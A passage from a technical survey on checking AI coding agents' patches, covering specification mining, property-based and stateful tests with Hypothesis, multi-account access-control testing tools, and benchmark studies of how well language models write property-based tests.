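| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% |

These scores understate how well the models understood the programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs for every model, and even when human experts had written the specifications, it could prove that they accept all correct outputs only 30.5% of the time. A failed proof could therefore mean a bad specification or a weak prover. Many attempts also failed because the model wrote invalid Rocq, which wouldn't matter to an evaluator who states rules as ordinary tests. Newer models may be much better at both proving specifications and writing valid Rocq.

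No specification that accepted every correct output was found to accept a wrong one. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the exercises being simple, which leaves little room for a specification to be too loose. A rule about an entire invoicing service can be too loose in many more ways. The known-bad patch from the previous section can check for this, because a rule that accepts the leaky export is too loose.

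### RepoNorm: checking a rule against the whole repository

RepoNorm, which He and colleagues published in October 2026, searches a repository for many kinds of rules before anyone assigns a coding task. It extracts stated rules from documents and configuration files and infers others from the code. The inference resembles Engler's method, but a language model proposes the rules and checks whether each piece of code follows them.

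The earlier guess about empty lists in Jinja, which was too broad, illustrates the steps:

1. A model notices similar behaviour in a few functions, here `first` and `random`, and proposes a general rule.
2. An ordinary program lists the functions that might be relevant. He and colleagues call this list the population. If it is too long to inspect in full, the program takes a sample and records how many functions it left out.
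3. The model labels each inspected function as support, a counterexample (here `sum` and `join`), irrelevant or unknown.
4. The model may narrow the rule once to exclude the counterexamples, and the system then repeats the check.

RepoNorm notes when functions share code. The functions `min` and `max` use the same helper, so their agreement doesn't count as independent support.

A second stage accepts the rule, rejects it or leaves it for review. It accepts a rule only if the current code or documents support it and no important conflict remains. The accepted rules go into a set of text files that a coding agent can consult, arranged by the part of the repository the rules govern. Preparing one set took about nine minutes on average.

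#### How accurate and complete the rules are

He and colleagues tested the system on the 121 tasks in RepoNormBench. GPT-6 Astra judged a sample of 300 accepted rules and found 258 (86%) correct in every detail. Two people independently rechecked its judgements on 140 of RepoNorm's rules. They agreed with each other on 126, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with them on 114 of those 126.

However, the accepted rules fully covered only 35 of the 160 rules relevant to the tasks (21.9%), and partly covered another 28. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the undecided candidates and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 52.5%, but precision fell to 75.2%. An evaluator who tested only the automatically accepted rules would therefore miss most of the rules relevant to the tasks.

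The extra guidance helped coding agents. The next table shows the average share of applicable rules each agent followed. CodeWiki generates general documentation for a repository. "Omitted rules" are rules the task description doesn't explicitly state. "Behavioural rules" concern how the software runs and the interfaces it offers.

| Model | Omitted rules: no guidance | Omitted rules: CodeWiki | Omitted rules: RepoNorm | Behavioural rules: no guidance | Behavioural rules: RepoNorm |
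|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.1% | 52.4% | 61.3% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 50.1% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4% | 42.8% | 49.7% | 87.6% | 90.3% |

RepoNorm raised compliance with omitted rules by 11% to 18% relative to no guidance, or about 6 to 9 percentage points. General documentation made almost no difference, so the improvement doesn't come simply from giving the agent more to read.

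Most of the gain was in rules about tests, documentation, changelogs and style. Compliance with behavioural rules was already high, which left little room for improvement. It barely changed, and the small differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that mined guidance would stop an agent from leaking invoices. It also didn't test RepoNorm's parts separately, so the contribution of the counterexample search is unknown.

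### When the existing code is wrong

A basic objection to all these methods is that mining recovers what a program does, while an evaluator needs to know what it should do. If the program has a bug, mining can turn the bug into a rule. Gabel and Su point out in *Testing Mined Specifications* that generalizing from examples is unsound and that mining tools commonly infer "false" specifications.

Suppose only accountants should see the private notes on an invoice, but every page of the invoicing service also sends the notes to clerks. Daikon could infer that responses to clerks always include the notes. Engler's method would report nothing, because no page differs from the rest. A hidden test based on the rule Daikon inferred would fail an agent that corrected the leak.

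A language model might flag the error from general knowledge, but the usual way of checking its suggestions can remove the right answer. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure in which a model generates specifications, a verification tool checks them against the program, and the system deletes or rewrites those that fail. Suppose the model correctly suggests that the leaky export should return only the caller's invoices. The tool can't verify this rule because the program violates it. The system might then delete the rule or replace it with "the export returns the requested invoices", which matches the program's faulty behavior.

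The usual defence of inferring rules from existing code is that working programs are mostly right. The project page *Specification Mining* states the principle as "Common behavior is correct behavior" and calls it probabilistic. This principle is reasonable for ranking candidate rules, but it works poorly when programmers have copied one mistake many times. Researchers have four other replies, and each addresses only part of the problem.

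Searching for code that contradicts a candidate rule can show that the rule is too broad or reflects a coincidental pattern. It can also reveal a bug, but only if at least one handler does the right thing. However, a contradiction can keep a cautious system from accepting a valid rule. RepoNorm doesn't accept a rule with an unresolved conflict, so an existing leak could prevent it from accepting tenant isolation.

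**Project history.** Earlier versions of the code may show that somebody introduced a pattern on purpose. If a developer added the tenant filter to five pages after a customer reported seeing another company's invoices, the filter is probably deliberate. Engler and colleagues suggest comparing new versions of stable code with old ones to check that changes preserve the earlier invariants.

RepoNorm uses history more cautiously, searching past changes only to answer a specific question about a candidate rule. It doesn't accept or reject a rule based on history alone. In Jinja, a past change moved one version of `first` into the same file as another and kept the "undefined" result for empty lists. RepoNorm counts this change as support for the rule, but doesn't count the moved code as an independent example.

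The simplest way to use history when evaluating a coding agent is to mine rules from the version before the agent's patch. The agent's mistakes then can't become evidence for a rule, although older bugs still can.

**Several implementations.** Two programs that do the same job are less likely to share a mistake than two pages that call the same helper function. Engler and colleagues compare the many file systems within one operating system and suggest comparing different versions of Unix. A disagreement between programs is a sign of a mistake, but doesn't show which program is wrong. If an invoicing service shows clerks private notes by mistake, comparing it with a separately written mobile interface that hides them would expose the leak. Another company's invoicing program would be much weaker evidence, because its owners may want different rules.

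**Expert confirmation.** Someone who knows what the owners want can reject a rule that merely describes a bug. Ammons and colleagues tested this on 16 programs that use the X11 window system's copy-and-paste mechanism. A published guide requires a program that takes control of the copied selection to supply the time of the event that triggered this. The miner couldn't find this rule when it learned from all the programs at once, because several of them broke it.

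They then started with one program's trace, which an expert had checked, and compared each further program with the rule mined so far. If the program fitted the rule, the miner added its trace automatically. If it didn't, the expert decided whether the rule was too narrow or the program had broken it. The expert had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces. Five programs broke the published rule, but only two of these violations were bugs. The other three programs used the mechanism for private communication, which the guide didn't cover. The final automaton had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the guide.

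Ammons and colleagues could check their result against that guide. For an unwritten rule, the expert's knowledge may be the only standard, so a candidate that the expert accepts by mistake can become a faulty test. The expert may also overlook a rule that the miner never proposed. An evaluator should therefore ask experts which rules are missing as well as which are wrong.

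## Testing a rule with generated inputs

Once an expert has confirmed a rule, someone has to write a test that fails when a patch breaks it. The original test for the CSV export missed the leak because its author had considered only one company. In property-based testing, the author states the rule once, and a program generates many examples to try to find one that breaks it.

### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

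*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presents a small property-based testing library for Haskell. The tester writes a property, which is a function that returns true if the rule holds in a given case, and a generator, which produces random cases. For example, reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. The paper also gives a faulty version of this rule, in which the tester forgets to swap the order, and a single random case, the lists [2] and [−2, 1], refutes it.

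QuickCheck tries 100 cases by default, starting with small ones and gradually making them larger. The tester doesn't need to write expected outputs, because the property is the oracle.

A random input that makes a test fail often contains a lot of irrelevant data, so these tools look for a smaller input that still makes it fail. Testers call this shrinking. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, added it by writing a function that lists smaller variants of a failing value.

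The tests below use Hypothesis, a Python library (MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds, 2019). *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains how it shrinks failing cases. Hypothesis generates each case from a sequence of random choices. To shrink a failing case, it shortens or simplifies that sequence, runs the generator again and keeps the new case if it still fails. In one example, a program crashes on unbalanced trees. The first failing tree has 12 branch points and comes from 25 yes-or-no choices. Hypothesis reduces it to three branch points and seven choices.

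The generator builds each smaller case, so the case still meets any conditions the generator guarantees. A tool that deleted an invoice directly from a failing case might leave its id in the export request, and the test would then check a different situation. Hypothesis doesn't always find the smallest possible failing case, but the one it finds is usually much easier to read than the original.

### A test with two companies

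In the next test, `new_db` returns an empty database. Each pair in `plan` represents one invoice and records which company owns it and whether a user from company 1 selects it for export.

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

pair = st.tuples(st.sampled_from([1, 2]), st.booleans())

@given(plan=st.lists(pair, max_size=8))
def test_export_never_leaks(plan):
    db = new_db()
    user = make_user(db, tenant_id=1)
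    own, asked = set(), []
    for tenant, selected in plan:
        invoice = make_invoice(db, tenant_id=tenant)
        if tenant == 1:
            own.add(invoice.id)
        if selected:
            asked.append(invoice.id)
    assert ids_in(export_csv(db, user, asked)) <= own
```

The last line requires every exported invoice to belong to company 1. The agent's export might first fail on a plan with five invoices:

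```
[(1, True), (2, False), (2, True), (1, False), (2, True)]
```

Hypothesis can shrink this to a single invoice:

```
Falsifying example: test_export_never_leaks(
    plan=[(2, True)],
)
```

In this case, the database contains one invoice, which belongs to company 2, but a user from company 1 can export it. The other four invoices are gone because the leak doesn't depend on them.

The corrected export passes, but an export that always returned an empty file would also pass, so the functional test is still necessary. If the service may reject a request that includes another company's invoice, the test should treat the rejection as an empty file.

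### Why the generator decides the result

This test finds the leak because it requests invoices that exist. Suppose instead that ids can be any number from 1 to 1,000,000, that company 2 has 10 invoices, and that each request contains one id chosen at random from the whole range. The probability that at least one of 100 requests names an invoice from company 2 is

1 − (1 − 10/1,000,000)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

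The leaky export would therefore pass this test 999 times out of 1,000. The table below compares four generators for the same property and faulty code.

| How the generator chooses an id | Chance per request of exposing the leak | Chance in 100 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number up to 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | about 300,000 |
| Any number up to 1,000, if all the ids are in that range | 1% | 63% | 299 |
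| From 20 invoices created in the test, 10 per company | 50% | almost 100% | 5 |
| From invoices created in the test, all from company 1 | 0% | 0% | impossible |

Real libraries don't choose numbers uniformly, so the exact figures would differ. For example, QuickCheck starts with small values and might soon try invoice 3. Starting small wouldn't help if the service used long random ids.

Some errors appear only with a particular combination of values. For example, the flaw in `get_invoice` appears only when a user from company 1 sends company 1's id with an invoice from company 2. If the generator chooses the company and the invoice independently, with both companies equally likely each time, a quarter of the requests have this combination. If it chooses an invoice and then fills in the company that owns it, none of the requests do.

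Claessen and Hughes warn that many passing cases can create a false sense of security. They tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. Of 100 accepted lists, 81 had at most one element, because short lists are more likely to be sorted by chance. In another project, they tested a program that tries to make two symbolic expressions equal by filling in their variables. More than 95% of the cases were trivial at first. Writing a generator that built pairs likely to match reduced the share to between 20% and 25%.

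QuickCheck can label test cases and report how many have each label. A tester of the invoice export should label and count the requests that include another company's invoice. If only two in 100 requests include one, the generator should be changed to produce more of them, even if every case passes.

### Comparing related runs

Metamorphic testing checks a relationship between several results when the tester doesn't know what any one of them should be. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*), which holds for every *x*. A tester can check a sine function against this rule without knowing the sine of any number.

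The read rule for tenant isolation has the same form. If only company 2's data changes, company 1's answers must stay the same. This test builds two databases and compares the answers:

```python
totals = st.lists(st.integers(1, 1000), max_size=5)

@given(ours=totals, theirs_1=totals, theirs_2=totals)
def test_answers_ignore_other_company(ours, theirs_1, theirs_2):
    def answers(theirs):
        db = new_db()                      # numbers invoices from 1
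        user = make_user(db, tenant_id=1)
        for total in ours:
            make_invoice(db, tenant_id=1, total=total)
        for total in theirs:
            make_invoice(db, tenant_id=2, total=total)
        ids = list(range(1, 11))           # covers every invoice
        return dashboard_total(db, user), export_csv(db, user, ids)

    assert answers(theirs_1) == answers(theirs_2)
```

The test creates company 1's invoices first so that they have the same ids in both databases. With the leaky export, the failure can shrink to a case where company 1 has no invoices and company 2 has a single $1 invoice in one database and none in the other. The test would also catch a dashboard that added up both companies' invoices, an error that a search for a planted customer name would miss.

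A test can miss the leak if it checks the wrong relationship. For example, exporting two invoices together should return the same rows as exporting them separately, but the leaky export also satisfies this rule because it returns whatever the user requests.

### Replaying one user's requests as another

A permission test can take requests that work for an accountant and send them as another user. In the code below, `request_as` sends a web request as a given user, and `permitted` implements the rule that only a company's accountants may mark its invoices as paid.

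```python
SECRET = "Quillfeather 8841"
REQUESTS = [
    ("GET",  "/invoices/{id}"),
    ("POST", "/invoices/export?ids={id}"),
    ("POST", "/invoices/{id}/pay"),
]
OTHERS = [(1, "clerk"), (2, "clerk"), (2, "accountant")]

def test_replay_as_other_users():
    for method, path in REQUESTS:
        for tenant, role in OTHERS:
            db = new_db()
            invoice = make_invoice(db, tenant_id=1,
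                                   status="sent", customer=SECRET)
            user = make_user(db, tenant_id=tenant, role=role)
            reply = request_as(db, user, method,
                               path.format(id=invoice.id))
            if not permitted(user, "read", invoice):
                assert SECRET not in reply.text
            if not permitted(user, "mark_paid", invoice):
                assert status_of(db, invoice.id) == "sent"
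```

There are only nine combinations, so a loop can try them all. A generator becomes useful when requests contain lists of ids or many optional fields. The test checks the response for leaked data and the database for forbidden changes. It doesn't rely on the status code, so it accepts either "forbidden" or "not found".

A refused request proves little if the request would have failed for everybody, for instance because of a mistyped address. The tester should therefore also send each request as the accountant and confirm that it works. Yang and colleagues included such controls when they attacked the flawed function for deleting access tokens. Users A and B belonged to the same organization and had its lowest role:

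1. A deleted one of A's own tokens, which showed that the request worked.
2. A tried to replace B's token with a new one, and the application answered "not found", so it normally protected other users' tokens.
3. A sent the delete request with the id of B's token, and the application accepted it.
4. B's token stopped working, and B's list of tokens was empty.

The last step confirmed, without relying on the application's reply, that the attack had succeeded. A tester has to replay every kind of request because, in this example, a test that tried only to replace B's token would have passed.

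### Generating sequences of operations

Some errors appear only after several operations. Suppose a user asks an agent to add payment reminders, and the agent writes this function:

```python
def remind(db, invoice):
    if invoice.status != "void":
        email_customer(invoice)
        invoice.status = "sent"
```

The functional test creates an invoice, sends it, calls `remind` and checks that the customer receives an email. The test passes, but `remind` also changes a paid invoice's status back to sent.

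*Stateful tests*, a guide in the documentation for the Hypothesis library, describes how to generate sequences of operations. The tester defines each available operation as a rule. Hypothesis chooses which rules to run, in what order and with which values. It can store results in a bundle, a named collection that later operations draw from, and it checks each invariant after every step. Hegel, a Rust library, has the same design.

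```python
from hypothesis.stateful import (
    Bundle, RuleBasedStateMachine, invariant, rule)

LEGAL = {("draft", "sent"), ("draft", "void"),
         ("sent", "paid"), ("sent", "void")}

class InvoiceLife(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    invoices = Bundle("invoices")

    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.db = new_db()
        self.last = {}                  # each invoice's previous status

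    @rule(target=invoices)
    def create(self):
        invoice = make_invoice(self.db, tenant_id=1)
        self.last[invoice.id] = "draft"
        return invoice.id

    @rule(id=invoices,
          action=st.sampled_from(["send", "pay", "void", "remind"]))
    def act(self, id, action):
        attempt(self.db, action, id)    # the service may refuse

    @invariant()
    def only_legal_changes(self):
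        for id, old in self.last.items():
            new = status_of(self.db, id)
            assert new == old or (old, new) in LEGAL
            self.last[id] = new

TestInvoiceLife = InvoiceLife.TestCase
```

When the test fails, Hypothesis prints a short program that reproduces the failure:

```
state = InvoiceLife()
var1 = state.create()
state.act(action='send', id=var1)
state.act(action='pay', id=var1)
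state.act(action='remind', id=var1)
state.teardown()
```

All four operations are necessary. The same invoice has to be created, sent and paid before a reminder can break the rule.

The bundle makes this sequence likely because it lets Hypothesis choose the same invoice repeatedly. If every action used a new invoice, the test could never find the error. Suppose the four actions are equally likely and the service correctly refuses illegal uses of `send`, `pay` and `void`. A draft becomes sent if `send` or `remind` happens before `void`, which has a probability of 2/3. The sent invoice then has a 1/2 chance of being paid before it is voided. Once it is paid, the next reminder exposes the error. With enough steps, the error would appear on about a third of invoices. By default, Hypothesis tries 100 sequences of up to 50 steps, so it would almost certainly find the error.

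Hypothesis checks the invariant only between operations, so this test would miss an illegal change that a single function made and then reversed.

Stateful tests can also compare a program with a simpler model of it. In the guide's example, Hypothesis performs the same operations on a database and an ordinary Python dictionary, then checks that they contain the same values. For the invoicing service, the dictionary could record which invoices each company should have.

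### Tools that test with several accounts

Duarte and colleagues describe dynamic testing for access control as sending requests from different accounts to a running application and comparing the responses. Existing tools automate much of this, but they differ in how they decide whether a response is wrong.

*Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) discusses a rule from an earlier tool, RESTler, that one user must not be able to access a resource another user created. The rule would catch the invoice leak, but it is too strict for many applications, where users such as administrators and forum moderators legitimately access other people's records. Ndebugre found the same problem in Kanboard, where an administrator had created a task and shared it with one of two other users. A rule that allowed only the owner to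 open the task wrongly blocked the user it was shared with.

Sahin and colleagues instead infer permissions from the requests the application rejects. They extended EvoMaster, which automatically generates requests to a web service. Their version needs a machine-readable description of the service and logins for at least two users. After EvoMaster explores the service, it combines parts of the requests it generated into new tests. If a user gets a "forbidden" response when deleting a record but can still overwrite it, the tool reports that a permission check is probably missing. Another test checks whether the service reveals which records exist by returning "forbidden" for some ids and "not found" for others.

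The new checks found more than 300 faults in 36 existing web services, but none was a missing authorization check of this kind. Only 15 of the services required a login. The tool reliably found such an error in a small artificial example, so the method can work, but the experiment provides little evidence about how often it would work in practice.

The method also depends on the service refusing some requests. The leaky CSV export accepts every request, and the tool doesn't report a missing check based on a successful read alone. The tool would probably miss the access-token flaw too, because it looks for a "forbidden" response at the same address, and that application returned "not found" at a different one. The two-company test catches the invoice leak because its author already knows who owns each invoice.

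*BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of choosing useful ids when testing PHP web applications. The tool explores the application under each user role and records the requests. A language model identifies the values that probably refer to protected records, such as `customer_id`. The tool then sends requests as one role with ids it recorded under another, much as a Hypothesis bundle reuses ids from earlier operations.

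BACFuzz also monitors the database commands that each request triggers, because an application's response doesn't always show what the request did. One application reported success when asked to update an administrator who didn't exist, although it hadn't changed anything. Another accepted a forbidden deletion and redirected the user to a different page. BACFuzz reports a possible flaw if the condition of a database command contains an id that the role shouldn't have, and then repeats the test with other values.

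On 20 applications, BACFuzz found 16 of 17 known flaws and 26 new ones. It covers only permissions based on roles, and its check could raise false alarms in an application like the invoicing service. Consider this command:

```sql
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'void' WHERE id = 7 AND tenant_id = 1;
```

If invoice 7 belongs to company 2, the command changes nothing, but BACFuzz's rule would still flag it because the forbidden id appears in the condition. Comparing the stored rows before and after the request would avoid this false alarm.

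### Limits of generated tests

Code can pass every generated case and still contain an error. If 1% of generated cases would expose the error, 100 independent cases miss it 37% of the time. If only one case in 1,000 would expose it, they miss it 90% of the time. Running more cases helps only if the generator can produce one that exposes the error.

The state machine above finishes each operation before it starts the next, so it can't reproduce the double payment in which two requests both read an invoice before either updates it. If each request has one read followed by one write, the four steps can happen in six different orders. In four of them, both reads happen before either write, and the customer can pay twice. The state machine produces only the other two. To test the four unsafe orders, the tester has to add pause points between the read and the write, and use the generator to select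 which request continues. Sending many requests at once is easier, but the gap between the read and the write may last only a few milliseconds, and a failure may not happen again on the next run. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for property-based testing, excludes errors that depend on the order of network events.

**New endpoints.** The replay test covers only the addresses in `REQUESTS`. If an agent adds another export at a new address, the test will keep passing until somebody adds that address to the list. Sahin and colleagues' tool can discover some undocumented operations by querying each documented address for the kinds of request it accepts, but it doesn't find addresses missing from the documentation. For most web frameworks, a tester can instead list the routes in the running application and make the test fail if any route has no assigned permission rule.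 Scheduled jobs and scripts don't appear in that list, so the tester has to find them separately.

The rule has to come from outside the generator, which can produce thousands of cases but can't determine whether support staff should see a customer's invoices. Stating a rule precisely can also take more work than expected. When Claessen and Hughes tested their program for matching symbolic expressions, they found no errors in the program but several in their description of what it should do. They thought writing the description correctly had perhaps taken more work than writing the program.

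Copying rules from a running application can turn its existing flaws into rules, as specification mining can. Ndebugre sent requests to 20 routes in two deliberately vulnerable applications as an anonymous visitor, an ordinary user, a record's owner and an administrator. Seven routes were less restricted than they should have been. One let any ordinary user download 1,590 user records.

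## How well AI agents write the properties

To write a property-based test, someone has to know the rule and build a generator that reaches the cases where code breaks it. Since 2025, researchers have had coding agents do both. Agents now build these generators fairly well, but most of the evidence comes from software that already had written rules.

### Searching published software for bugs

Maaz and colleagues built an agent that looks for properties in Python packages, writes tests for them with the Hypothesis library, runs the tests and reports the failures it considers genuine. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular packages. The agent may test only properties that are stated in the code's comments or function docstrings, or implied by how other code uses it.

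The agent produced 984 bug reports. A model scored them, and two of the researchers read 50 chosen at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% of these valid, and 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The sample is small, so the true share of valid reports in that group could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. The two readers often disagreed at first (kappa 0.31, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

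One valid report concerned an Amazon toolkit function that splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested whether joining the chunks restores the original, and found that the function returned the first chunk over and over. In another report, the agent inferred a rule that the code wasn't meant to follow. The web library Requests has a class called `LookupDict`, built on Python's ordinary dictionary, so the agent tested whether it behaves like one. It doesn't, but a maintainer had already explained that it isn't supposed to.

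In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (October 2026), Naziri, Qin and colleagues tried the same agent on ten programs of five kinds: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and engines that run language models. They tested two models, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash, and chose Opus 5 for the bug search because its tests exercised more of the code. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet answered the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports. Only 24 of the 180 reports were for crashes or hangs. The rest were for wrong results, which a test can detect only if it contains a rule about the right result.

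The low rejection rate applies to reports that had passed two filters. A model discarded likely false alarms, and then the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug. In a separate experiment, they sampled 30 of the agent's unfiltered test failures, and only nine were real bugs. An evaluator who treated every failure of an agent-written test as a fault in the patch would therefore reject many correct patches.

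Naziri and colleagues also examined where the properties came from. In a sample of 500 tests, weighted to represent the full set, documentation contained the property in 78% of cases and code in 14%. A model assigned these labels, and a second model agreed with it on 75% of the tests they both labelled.

Even a documented rule can be hard to check if the program's output doesn't show the relevant behaviour. The manual for cronie, which runs scheduled jobs, explains which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a line. The agent got around this by writing a file with 1,000 settings, the maximum, and adding the line in question. Cronie reports an error only if it reads that line as another setting.

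### Finding 365 planted bugs

An agent's reports don't show how many bugs it missed. In May 2026, Jing and colleagues introduced PBT-Bench to measure this. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and grouped them into 100 problems. The libraries' existing tests still pass with the bugs in place. The agent receives the faulty library and its documentation, which is the only basis for judging correct behavior. A bug counts as found if at least one of the agent's tests fails on the faulty library and passes once the researchers remove only that bug. They later added results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8.

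Each model worked with two prompts. The open prompt asks for a test that fails because of a bug, and says there may be several. The guided prompt requires Hypothesis, asks for tests of everything in the documentation, and describes useful kinds of properties. The table shows recall, the average share of bugs found.

| Model | Open prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
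| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

With the open prompt, Opus 4.8 found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. It typically wrote two tests, while Sonnet 4.6 wrote eight. Jing and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 a shorter prompt that kept the instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the documentation but left out the advice about kinds of property. Its recall was 80.8%, almost the same as with the full guidance. Opus 4.8 could therefore write the tests without that advice, and its low score with the open prompt reflects how it interpreted the request.

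The hardest bugs appear only across several calls, such as when a reminder reopens a paid invoice. The eight models in the original experiment found 66% of the simplest bugs and 51% of the hardest. Opus 4.8 found 88% of the simplest and 76% of the hardest.

Jing and colleagues also sampled bugs that agents had missed with the guided prompt. In 31% of these cases, the test discarded the inputs that trigger the bug. For example, one bug affected searches for values already in a sorted list, and Sonnet 4.6's test skipped all of those values. A test of the invoice export could miss a bug in the same way if it discarded requests for another company's invoices as invalid. In another 31% of cases, the generator's range of values didn't include the trigger.

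Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, noticed that the documents supplied with PBT-Bench sometimes describe the planted bugs outright, and replaced them with new documents based on the libraries' websites. With these, Claude Opus 5 still found 85% of the bugs using a version of Maaz and colleagues' prompt and 88% using a new prompt, so high recall doesn't depend on those descriptions.

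Ordinary example-based tests can catch faults that property-based tests miss. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4 Sonnet wrote both kinds of test for 16 short exercises with faulty solutions. Each kind exposed 11 of the faults, and together they exposed 13.

### The independence argument

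If one agent writes the code and another writes the properties, both could make the same mistake. A common argument holds that the test author should therefore get its rules from somewhere other than the code:

1. A test exposes an error only if it rejects what the faulty code does.
2. An author who reads faulty code tends to treat its behaviour as intended.
3. Therefore such an author's tests tend to accept the code's errors.
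4. An author who takes the rules from an independent source avoids this bias.
5. Therefore the rules should come from a source independent of the code.

The first premise is true of any test. The second is a claim about how models behave, which *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested on small Python functions. Each function had a short description that left out some edge cases. For example, `clamp` forces a number into a given range, but its description doesn't cover the case where the lower limit is above the upper one. A separate list of rules requires an error in that case.

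Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests. Its prompt contained the description plus either the rules or a reminder to test invalid inputs and edge cases. The prompt normally left out the code, but Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the experiment on 24 faulty functions with the code included.

| What the test author received | Faults caught, code hidden | Faults caught, code shown |
|---|---|---|
| Description and reminder | 7 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
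| Description and rules | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

This strongly supports the second premise when the author has no other source for the missing rules. The second row also shows that reading the code does no harm if the author already has those rules.

The bias isn't always so complete. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, cite an earlier study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered the fault detection rate from 25% to about 14%. In their own experiment, they planted faults in 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, then had a model write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, so they would obstruct a later repair, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault.

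That result is weaker evidence for the second premise than it seems, because the model had to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code or the attempts ran out. That procedure would produce tests that accept faults even if the model had no bias. But many test-writing tools work this way, and an evaluator shouldn't use them to judge a patch, because discarding every test that fails on the patch also discards the tests that expose its errors.

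#### Whether the independent source contains the rule

The fourth premise holds only if the independent source includes the relevant rule. In Haeri and Ghelichi's main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 functions, 30 of them faulty. Tests based on the list of rules caught all 30 faults, and tests based on the same rules in paragraph form caught 27. Tests written from only the description and a reminder to test edge cases caught 18. When the test author was asked to plan its test cases without the rules, its tests caught two. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid input from the list, the tests caught only six. The remaining tests were still accurate, so their results would not have revealed that rules were missing.

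These figures measure how much the missing information helps, and part of the gap comes from choices that nobody could infer. One model's function for splitting a sum of money returned an empty list when given zero shares. The hidden rule required an error, but an empty list is defensible. The figure of 18 also isn't stable. When Haeri and Ghelichi ran Sonnet 4.6 through a different service, it caught all 30 faults without the rules. On fully described exercises from HumanEval+, the rules didn't help. Tests based on them caught 13 of 22 faults, and tests without them caught 14.

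An agent might write the missing rules itself. Haeri and Ghelichi asked Sonnet 4.6 to derive rules from the descriptions alone, and tests based on those rules caught 47% of the faults. When they told it to focus on errors and boundary cases, the tests caught every fault but also rejected a third of the correct functions. For example, one of its rules required a function that reads Roman numerals to treat "iv" as an error, although the real rules allow lower-case letters.

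A fresh session of the same model provides only limited independence. On functions whose edge cases come from published standards, eight sets of tests written separately without the rules caught far fewer faults combined than one set written from the rules. A model can also describe the code first and then base the tests on that description. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that this can change how the code's errors influence the tests, but the description still comes from the code.

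### Starting from the requirements or from the code

Shukla and colleagues took the argument from small functions to complete applications. They used 25 applications that Claude Opus 4.6 or Opus 5 had built from a requirements document. Two agents, both running Opus 5, then wrote property-based tests for each one:

- The requirements-first agent had to write down its invariants from the requirements before opening the code. It could then read the code to look for inputs that might break them, and could revise the list. This is the method called Spec-Driven PBT.
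- The code-first agent used Maaz and colleagues' method and never saw the requirements.

The requirements-first and code-first agents together found 169 candidate bugs. They had 70 in common, the requirements-first agent alone found another 56, and the code-first agent alone found another 43. The last two groups contained different kinds of bug.

| Kind of bug | Found only by requirements-first | Found only by code-first |
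|---|---|---|
| Wrong states, stale or damaged data | 19 | 5 |
| Wrong calculations and business logic | 15 | 8 |
| Mishandled input | 9 | 21 |
| Overlapping or half-finished operations | 7 | 4 |
| Access control, identity and unsafe content | 6 | 5 |

The requirements for a photo-sharing application specify that following a public account takes effect immediately. The requirements-first agent tested this rule with six different histories between two users, and one failed. When a user had asked to follow a private account and its owner then made it public, that user's next attempt to follow it stayed "pending". The code consistently returned the old status, so a code-first agent would have had no contradiction to notice.

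The code-first agent did better where parts of the code handled the same input inconsistently. In an online shop, some pages properly rejected a malformed quantity while others crashed. The requirements didn't cover malformed quantities, but reading the code revealed the difference.

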